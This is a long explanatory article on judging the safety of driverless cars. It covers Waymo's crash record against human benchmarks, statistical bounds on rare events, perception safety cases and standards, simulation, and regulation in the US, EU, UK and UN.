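Reporting rules differ between automated cars and human drivers even more than the roads they drive on. Until June 2025, NHTSA's order on crash reporting covered almost any physical contact involving an automated car. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes to the police. Of the collisions Waymo reported that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make Waymo look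 far worse than it is.

Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that involve an injury or an airbag deployment. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This correction comes from national data and may not fit each city, but without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

Towing is a less reliable measure of severity, because companies often tow a car that can't continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators of automated cars and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, but 159 in which the other vehicle was.

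The two rates must also count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would conclude that an average fleet crashed about 75% more often than human drivers.

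### Waymo's record by severity

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the count alone determines how uncertain the rate is. Waymo's published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the average were higher than 8.8, three or fewer crashes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were lower than 0.6, three or more would be just as unlikely.

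The table applies this method to the hub's figures. The intervals treat the human rate as exact. This ignores little random error, because the rate is based on billions of miles, but the intervals also leave out any other errors in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
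| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most, from an expected 404 to 15. A car can do less to prevent another driver from running into it, and rear-end crashes fell only from an expected 169 to 88. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

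Minor crashes are more common than severe ones, so researchers could measure them first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators as enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events, but not in severe ones. As driverless mileage grew, Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. Over 56.7 million miles, there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to Waymo's summary.

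Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of its advantage.

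### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, took a different approach to the reporting problem. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. They didn't treat a crash as reportable just because it scraped an expensive lidar housing.

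Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, and uncertainty in the crash count alone gives an interval of about 59% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove the difference. Jang used a language model to apply a similar rule and got a reportable share of 27%. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would still leave its rate 60% below the human rate.

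The reduction in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) varied by city: 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Another likely reason is that the institute's benchmark was the average rate for each whole urban area, which is too low if Waymo drives mostly in the dense centre, as in the downtown example.

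The institute made its judgements independently, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. The study is also a preprint. An earlier paper, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates with those of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate over about one million miles, while Cruise's was significantly higher. So one company's low crash rate is little evidence that driverless cars in general are safe.

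Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For people in ordinary traffic, the ratio is one to one. This fits the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Jang's method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

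### Disputes over the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA calls the human safety bar "way too low", and the human average does include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from the status quo, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For some internal tests, Waymo uses a simulated attentive driver instead.

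Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs. But a company that only matched the average would put many passengers in a car that drives worse than they do.

Robotaxis often drive without passengers, which also complicates comparisons of injury rates because there are fewer people to injure. In Jang's sample, 44% of crashes involving occupied automated cars caused an injury, compared with 14% for empty ones and 66% for human-driven cars. The absence of occupants accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

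As a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as crashes of the occupied cars in Jang's sample, its injury-crash rate would rise by just over half, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 72%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction. This is a good reply because empty seats can't affect that outcome.

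Other differences are harder to adjust for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare crash rates at the same time of day. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also criticize the data for coming only from urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore don't apply to snowy cities, unmapped roads or freeways.

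### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten police-reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, some of which may have happened under human supervision. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox had not published its driverless mileage. Ten crashes in one million miles would be more than twice the human rate in the study, while ten in ten million miles would be a quarter of it. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes, and its driverless mileage was also unavailable.

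For Tesla's FSD, much of the public evidence consists of complaints and investigation files. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), from the investigation of traffic violations it opened in October 2025, listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and fires and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million vehicles. The file doesn't include the miles driven with FSD engaged. Even with that figure, a crash rate would describe the software and the supervising driver together. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes, no crash is recorded, although a driverless car might have crashed after the same mistake. The driver may also create risk by paying less attention. To assess Tesla's robotaxis, researchers would need separate crash and mileage data for cars with nobody supervising.

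Baidu and Pony.ai, among others, run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and the US crash-reporting order doesn't cover those trips. Researchers could not compare a company with Waymo using only its total mileage and its own count of serious accidents. They would also need a fixed definition of a crash, the driverless share of the mileage, and human crash rates for the same Chinese streets. Using an American benchmark instead would mix differences in traffic, roads and police reporting with differences in the software.

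### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true death rate is λ per mile, and deaths are independent, the probability of such a record is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, applied the 3/n rule from earlier sections to the US average of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. At NHTSA's early estimate for 2024, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need 250 million miles.

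The test is hard to pass even for a good fleet. A fleet as safe as the average would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have a 55% chance. After one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the required distance at the 2024 rate grows to about 395 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Waymo drove 50 million driverless miles in that period, which puts the upper bound on its death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, five times the 2024 average. The absence of deaths is therefore reassuring but only weak evidence of safety.

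Waymo's 271.3 million miles now exceed the 250 million that the rule requires, but the rule applies only if nobody has died. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports them together with serious injuries. If none of the three crashes in that category was fatal, the upper bound would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, it would be 2.9, well above the national average.

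The national average is also a rough benchmark for Waymo. It includes everyone killed on US roads, including freeways and rural highways, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. The large fall in serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, since most of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death. But this conclusion is inferred from injuries rather than measured from deaths.

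### When failures come in clusters

All of these intervals assume that crashes are independent. Failures caused by shared software often aren't. Waymo's 13 entries into freeway work zones in the spring of 2026 fell on three dates, with one, five and seven entries (NHTSA, 2026). If they had been independent, the relative standard error of the count, which is its typical error as a share of the total, would be

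√13 / 13 ≈ 28%

But entries on the same date probably shared a cause, so it makes more sense to treat the dates as the random events, each of which brings a group of entries. The relative standard error is then

√(1² + 5² + 7²) / 13 = √75 / 13 ≈ 67%

Squaring the group sizes gives large groups more weight, because one more or one fewer day with a large group would change the total a lot. By this measure, the 13 entries provide about as much information as two or three independent ones.

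If the 13 entries were independent, they would be compatible with a long-run average of 7 to 22 over the same period. Grouped by date, they are compatible with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 dates, or about 3 to 38 entries at the average group size. Even this range is optimistic, because the two April dates both involved missed ramp signs in Phoenix and may have had one cause. The rate could therefore easily appear to halve or double after a software update by chance.

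Ordinary crashes probably cluster much less, because most involve different road users in different places. If clustering doubled the variance of Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes, the interval for the reduction would widen from 79–85% to about 78–86%. Moderate clustering would therefore barely change the comparison with human drivers.

The bound on deaths is less reliable because a faulty update or an earthquake could cause several deaths in one day after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles. If no such event occurred during those miles, they don't count as independent tests of one.

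### What old miles show about new software

The calculations also assume that the rate stays constant, although Waymo keeps changing the software. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them by release would leave too few for each release, and it notes that most of the miles are recent. The pooled miles are a reasonable basis for estimating the fleet's effect so far, but a weaker one for predicting how the next release will perform.

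One way to allow for software changes is to count each mile driven under an earlier release as a fraction of a mile under the current one. For example, a fleet might have driven 200 million miles under earlier releases and 20 million under the current one, all without a death.

| Weight given to old miles | Effective miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 220 million | 1.4 |
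| 50% | 120 million | 2.5 |
| 0% | 20 million | 15 |

No formula gives the right weight for miles driven on older software. A small change to the display for passengers leaves nearly all the old evidence relevant, but a new detection network might not. Even a change that seems unrelated can matter, as the prediction update behind the school-bus recall did. That fault didn't appear in millions of earlier miles because the older software didn't have it.

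A large fleet can at least test each release quickly. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by December 2025, and it added about 92 million there in the next six months, or 3.5 million a week. At that rate, a release used for eight weeks would cover 28 million miles. The table shows how many events to expect in that distance.

| Outcome | At the human rate | At Waymo's rate so far |
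|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 106 | 19 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 45 | 8 |
| Serious injury or death | 6 | 0.3 |
| Death, at the 2024 US average | 0.3 | Not published |

Eight weeks are therefore enough to detect a release that injures people as often as human drivers do, but not a doubling of the serious-injury rate. Doubling would raise the expected number of crashes from 0.3 to 0.6, and the most likely count is zero in both cases. A company will usually have issued several newer releases in the time it would take to drive enough miles to measure deaths under one.

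### What a low crash rate says about perception

Waymo's cars could hardly have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians if they often failed to detect people in front of them. The crash record is therefore evidence that perception works well in the conditions that make up most of the mileage. But the crash rate is an average across conditions, so it can't show how well perception works in any one of them.

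Suppose fog makes up 1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars are ten times as likely to have an injury crash per mile in fog as in clear air. Its overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would then combine a rate of about 0.6 in clear air with about 6 in fog. The rate in fog would be well above the human average of 3.77 for all weather, even though Waymo's overall rate would still be 82% below that average. To find out whether the cars do better than people in fog, researchers would also need the human rate in fog, which the annual mileage data don't provide.

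Other parts of the system can also hide perception errors. A planner that leaves wide gaps may prevent a collision with a cyclist the detector found late. The map can compensate for a misjudged object, as it did with utility poles before the Phoenix collision. Remote staff can resolve a scene that the software can't interpret. If the company later relaxes the planner, drives where its maps are worse or has fewer remote staff per car, the same perception errors could start causing crashes. A crash also doesn't necessarily indicate a perception error, since some crashes result from bad planning after correct detection, and many of Waymo's rear-end crashes began with another driver's mistake.

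Some perception failures don't enter the comparison. The hub counts only collisions on surface streets, so it omits all 24 entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 and every time a Waymo car passed a school bus without hitting anyone. California's regulator could therefore call the cars an imminent hazard on freeways even though the same fleet had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes on city streets. The freeway ban concerned the risk of hitting workers, which crash counts don't measure until somebody is hurt.

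## Arguing that a perception system is safe enough

A fleet's crash rate is an average over all conditions. To cover particular conditions, such as rainy nights, developers write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The developer splits this into smaller claims, each narrow enough for evidence to support or refute. An assessor checks the evidence and looks for hazards that none of the claims cover.

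### Limits, distances and an allowed miss rate

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars detect pedestrians in time at night in rain. The company and its figures are invented.

The company must first state the conditions its safety claim covers. It allows driving on rainy nights only on lit streets, at up to 30 mph, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. As evidence, it can show logs of where and when its cars drove, and tests in which the cars detected when conditions went beyond these limits. The argument fails if the car can't tell whether it is within a limit. Few cars carry a rain gauge, so the software may have to infer the rainfall from noise in the lidar data and could mistake a downpour for moderate rain. The company must also define "pedestrian" broadly enough. Uber's design before the Tempe crash, for example, did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

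The next step is to set the required detection distance. At 30 mph, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 29 metres to stop. The company therefore requires a confirmed track at 30 metres. Brake tests with worn tyres and measurements of the software's delays would support that figure.

Few detectors may meet the 30-metre requirement. In the Virginia tests by Jiang and colleagues, five camera detectors detected a dummy pedestrian on a rainy night at average distances of 5 to 24 metres. With the same delay and braking, a car could stop within 24 metres from speeds up to 27 mph, and within 5 metres from speeds up to 10 mph. The requirement also doesn't protect someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, so the safety case needs a separate claim about speed near parked vehicles, and an assessor should check that it exists.

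The company then sets an allowed rate of late detections, counting a detection as late if the pedestrian has no confirmed track at 30 metres. Suppose it tolerates one collision from late detection per 100 million miles of rainy night driving. If the cars must brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles in these conditions, they will have 100,000 such encounters over that distance. If one late detection in ten leads to a collision, the company can allow ten late detections, or one in 10,000 encounters.

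This number depends on the streets as much as on the detector. If the company starts serving a nightlife district with five times as many encounters per mile, the same detector will lead to five times as many collisions per mile. The one-in-ten assumption also relies partly on pedestrians getting out of the way.

### Testing whole encounters

By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a late detection to support a claimed late-detection rate of one in 10,000. That would take 30 million miles of rainy night driving. If rainy nights made up 2% of Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, and its cars met pedestrians at the rate assumed here, they would have had about 5,400 such encounters. Even if none involved a late detection, that would only show that the rate was below about one in 1,800.

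Developers therefore add staged encounters on test tracks, but these encounters are often unrepresentative. For example, 500 runs with one dummy in one raincoat provide little evidence about how the detector handles other people and clothes.

Frame-level scores can be even more misleading. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians in 90% of frames. At ten frames a second and 30 mph, the car gets about 15 frames as it approaches from 50 to 30 metres. If detections in any three of those frames confirm the pedestrian's track, and misses are independent, the car fails to confirm it in about one encounter in 100 billion. But suppose 5% of pedestrians wear dark, wet clothes that hide them in every frame, and the detector misses the others in about 5% of frames. It still finds pedestrians in about 90% of frames overall, but the car now fails in about one encounter in 20. An assessor should therefore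 ask for results per encounter, including the longest run of missed frames in each.

A developer may also multiply the camera's miss rate by the lidar's to get a very small combined miss rate. This assumes that the two sensors miss objects independently, but rain impairs both, so the argument needs a measured rate of how often both miss the same object in rain.

### The monitor, the fallback and unknown conditions

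The company's cars will sometimes meet heavier rain than the limit allows. If this happens in 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and the detector is late in one in 20 of those, they alone would produce one late detection per 2,000 encounters overall, five times the allowed rate. To cut that to half the allowed rate, a monitor would have to catch 90% of the heavy-rain encounters early enough for the car to slow down.

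The best evidence for the monitor is its record in encounters where the detector failed. If water on the lens affects both the monitor and the detector, the monitor might catch 90% of all heavy rain but only half of the encounters in which the detector is late. Heavy rain would then cause late detection of one pedestrian in 4,000, still two and a half times the whole allowance.

The car's fallback is to slow down or pull over. Developers can test this with wet and partly blocked sensors and record how often the car reaches a safe place. Tests on single cars can miss a limit on how many cars can get help at once. A storm may trigger hundreds of requests for help at the same time, as the San Francisco power cut did.

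No list of tests covers every condition, but developers can estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose reviewers sort 5,000 encounters by type and find ten types that occurred only once, such as a person under a poncho pushing a wheelchair. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type as

10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

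If the detector were late for one in 20 of these unfamiliar pedestrians, those late detections would use up the whole allowance. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort the encounters, and it doesn't apply if the company moves to a new city.

### What the standards cover

Five documents deal with different parts of such an argument.

| Document | Subject | Example for rainy nights |
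|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The camera image freezes |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system that has no fault | A working camera can't separate a dark coat from wet asphalt |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in vehicles | The training data contain too few rainy nights |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of a whole automated driving system | Detector, monitor and fallback don't fit together |
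| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Nobody has justified the one-in-ten assumption |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The highest grade, D, comes with a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target suits components with measurable failure rates. It doesn't apply when a detector works as designed and still misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure.

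ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as headlights reflected in a puddle, to turn unknown hazards into known ones. They then change the design or restrict the operating domain until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops supervising.

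ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to machine learning. It covers how developers choose and check data, set safety requirements for a model and monitor it in use. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance for entire Level 3 and 4 systems. Both are specifications, which ISO publishes with less formal agreement than its full standards.

Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard that requires independent assessment and lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case must address. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If the company's logs recorded late detections in one encounter in 2,000, the indicator would show that the one-in-10,000 claim was false, even if nobody had been hurt.

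None of the five documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so a developer could follow them all and still choose a poor target.

*Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024) argues that safety research lacks a procedure for turning lists of hazards into numbers that a car can use. The thesis works through one for a shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo. It first identifies how perception errors could cause harm, then estimates the error in pedestrians' positions separately for different zones around the bus. A decision model uses these estimates to choose between driving normally, reducing the top speed, and reducing the top speed while also leaving more room around obstacles. Zhang reports safer behaviour in simulations with unpredictable pedestrians and on recorded drives in changing weather.

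### Perception error models and simulation

Simulation can supply the thousands of encounters that road tests can't. One approach generates artificial camera images and laser echoes and runs the real detector on them. This tests the detector directly but needs a lot of computation and a realistic model of rain.

A perception error model skips the sensor signals and adds errors to the true scene:

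perceived scene = true scene + error

Engineers compare a detector's output with labelled road data, then fit a model of how often it misses or misplaces objects, depending on distance, occlusion and object type. A simulator uses this model to add errors to the scene that the planner receives. Engineers can then see which errors cause collisions and which are harmless.

The model must also reproduce how long errors last. Andrea Piazzoni and colleagues built such a model from Apollo, an open-source driving system, and the nuScenes dataset. They used hidden Markov models, in which the chance of a miss depends on an unobserved state that can persist from frame to frame. In a simpler version, the detector misses 10% of frames overall, and a miss continues into the next frame 95% of the time. If an encounter with a pedestrian lasts 15 frames, the detector then misses the pedestrian in every frame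 in about 5% of encounters. If the simulator drew misses independently for each frame at the same 10% rate, this would almost never happen.

Serious errors are rare, so engineers can simulate them more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards. This method, called importance sampling, takes much less computation than simulating errors at their real rate. If engineers estimate that a long miss occurs in one real encounter in 100,000, they can include it in one simulated encounter in ten and give each resulting collision a weight of 1/10,000. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimated risk from long misses will be 100 times too low.

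Engineers test a simulator by checking its predictions against results they did not use to build it. Suppose a simulator predicts two late detections in 200 rainy track runs, and the real car has twelve. If the runs are independent and the simulator is right, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 sets of runs, so the simulator is wrong. If it had predicted twelve, the agreement would support its estimates for failures that occur in about 6% of encounters. It would be much weaker evidence for its estimates of failures that occur once in 10,000. Engineers should also compare how long the misses last and where the car starts to brake in the simulator and on the track, because two errors can cancel out in the total number of late detections.

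Good scores on standard accuracy measures may not be enough to show that a perception system is safe. Using the CARLA simulator, Jonathan Sadeghi and colleagues systematically found perception errors that scored well on the usual measures but still made the planner fail.

Regulators have begun to examine such evidence. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex, published on EUR-Lex, on how to judge the credibility of virtual tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a similar framework for the new UN rules on automated driving.

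### How regulators use safety arguments

Governments differ mainly in who must be convinced before cars carry the public.

| Authority | Before service | After service starts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | State agencies issue permits | Agencies can restrict or suspend permits |
| EU | An authority assesses and approves the vehicle type | Reporting duties and possible withdrawal of approval |
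| UK | The government authorises the vehicle under a 2024 act not yet fully in effect | Monitoring and sanctions |

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. Companies can therefore introduce new technology quickly, but NHTSA learns about most perception failures after they happen, and the first evidence of a defect may come from public roads. In Waymo's school-bus case, Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to The Straits Times.

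California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. To get a deployment permit, a company must describe its operating domain, summarise its tests and certify that it considers the cars safe. It also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers without a driver. The state can withdraw approval for part of the operating domain without stopping the whole service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

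The EU requires an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. Its 2022 regulation on automated driving includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the 2024 US average. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

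### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the same technical rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the US, China, the EU, Japan and Britain backed the rules.

Regulation 185, the version for countries that use type approval, was not yet in force at the start of December. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the regulation. It takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals.

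The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which countries don't have to recognise each other's approvals. Each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, concluded that the US almost certainly would not bring them into US law.

Under the rules, manufacturers must submit a safety case, describe the operating domain, undergo audits of their safety management and monitor their cars after sale. The cars must also record safety-related data. Authorities can question the simulations and demand more tests. But Sidley notes that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements. It required a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", without specifying a distance or miss rate. An authority would therefore have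 to judge whether a detection distance of 30 metres and a miss rate of one in 10,000 were acceptable on a rainy night. Two authorities could reach different answers, and a lenient approval would still be valid in the other countries.

In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

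### Federal proposals in the US

NHTSA is planning a different kind of rule, which would list "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask for public comment and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

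Objective tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, and a company can't pass them with a persuasive document. But a developer can tune its software to a published test, so a car could stop for the test dummy in the test's rain conditions and still miss a person under an umbrella. A safety case can cover more conditions, but it depends on an assessor with the expertise and independence to reject it. Using both would work better than using either alone.

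NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. The change would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, but it doesn't address how well such a car perceives the road.

Congress has considered several bills:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case, which manufacturers would certify themselves. It would have to describe the sensors' capabilities and how the system handles pedestrians and cyclists, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February and was waiting for the full committee on 1 May, as Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reported.
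- The Stay in Your Lane Act, a Senate bill, would make manufacturers define an operating domain and prohibit driving outside it.
- The BUILD America 250 Act, released in May, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks. A truck's safety case would have to show that it is at least as safe as one driven by a human, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

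The SELF DRIVE Act would also raise the limit on vehicles exempt from some federal standards, from 2,500 to 90,000. The current limit hasn't stopped Waymo from running more than 4,000 cars, which have ordinary controls and so aren't subject to it. A draft of the bill would create a national database of crash reports and quarterly mileage, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage. But FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* notes that the database would replace NHTSA's current reporting order and that states could no longer demand the same crash reports.

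A safety case is a weaker check when a company certifies its own system, because the company chooses the claims, the evidence and the acceptable risk, and has a financial interest in the result. An outside assessor would have less reason to overlook a false assumption, but could still miss one.

### Better on average or safe in each situation

These rules reflect a dispute about what developers should have to prove. One standard is that the cars cause less harm on average than human drivers. The other is that they pose no unreasonable risk in any identifiable situation, such as driving through a freeway work zone or encountering a school bus.

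The best argument for judging safety by the average is that delay also causes deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing automated cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If a regulator keeps robotaxis off the road on rainy nights, many passengers will ride with human drivers instead. This could increase deaths even if the robotaxis drive worse in rain than in clear weather.

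Developers can also object that almost any system fails if critics divide its driving into enough situations. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 200 situations, and analysts test each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm. About ten situations will seem more dangerous than human driving by chance.

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen reply in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a good average can hide harm to particular groups and negligent driving. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would kill 100 people, including two road workers, and robotaxis would kill 20, including six road workers. Total deaths would fall by 80%, but the road workers' risk would triple. A court also wouldn't excuse a human driver for hitting a worker in a coned-off lane just because the driver had an excellent record. Critics can add that nobody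 knows a new system's average death rate when a regulator has to decide whether to allow it.

In practice, the two sides overlap. Waymo's safety-case framework, published in 2023, aims for the absence of unreasonable risk and doesn't rely only on crash statistics. The draft UN rules required both freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least as good as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It is harder to decide when a risk in one situation becomes unreasonable. The critics' case is strongest when the developer knows about a hazard and can avoid it with little disruption. Keeping cars off a closed ramp adds only a few minutes per trip, so a good record elsewhere is a poor reason to accept the risk. If avoiding a hazard would mean suspending a service that is much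 safer than human driving, the service's average safety record deserves more weight.

### When a validated fix fails

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, after a June update meant to prevent this. Little changed by the average standard, because none of the 2026 entries involved a collision. But an average predicts future safety only if developers can repair faults before the cars meet them more often or in worse circumstances. If fixes fail while the fleet grows, the same faults could start to cause harm.

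The recurrence is much more damaging under the standard based on situations. Waymo had already identified the hazard, released a remedy and resumed freeway driving, so a claim that it had the hazard under control would have been false. The Straits Times reported that Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances", but a situation that has already led to one recall is clearly identifiable.

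The failure should also reduce confidence in other fixes that passed the same kind of tests. Suppose 80% of a company's fixes work, and its tests pass 95% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. A fix that passes then has about a 7% chance of not working. If assessors conclude from the recurrence that the tests pass 60% of fixes that don't work, that chance rises to about 14% for every fix that passed them.

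By the end of June 2026, Waymo had completed fixes for five problems: towed vehicles, utility poles, chains and gates, school buses, and freeway work zones. Similar incidents are known to have followed two of the five fixes, although some of the later school-bus violations may have had a different cause. Two out of five is compatible with a long-run recurrence rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, which is too wide a range to judge how reliable Waymo's fixes are. The known incidents still justify asking for stronger evidence before the company lifts a restriction.

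SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify the UN rules, would require manufacturers to explain the root cause of collisions during testing. If the automated system contributed, they would have to show before approval how they had dealt with the cause. This requirement would not cover a car that drove between cones without a collision. For its next fix to freeway driving, Waymo could set a maximum failure rate in advance and test the finished software on road closures its engineers had not used in developing it.
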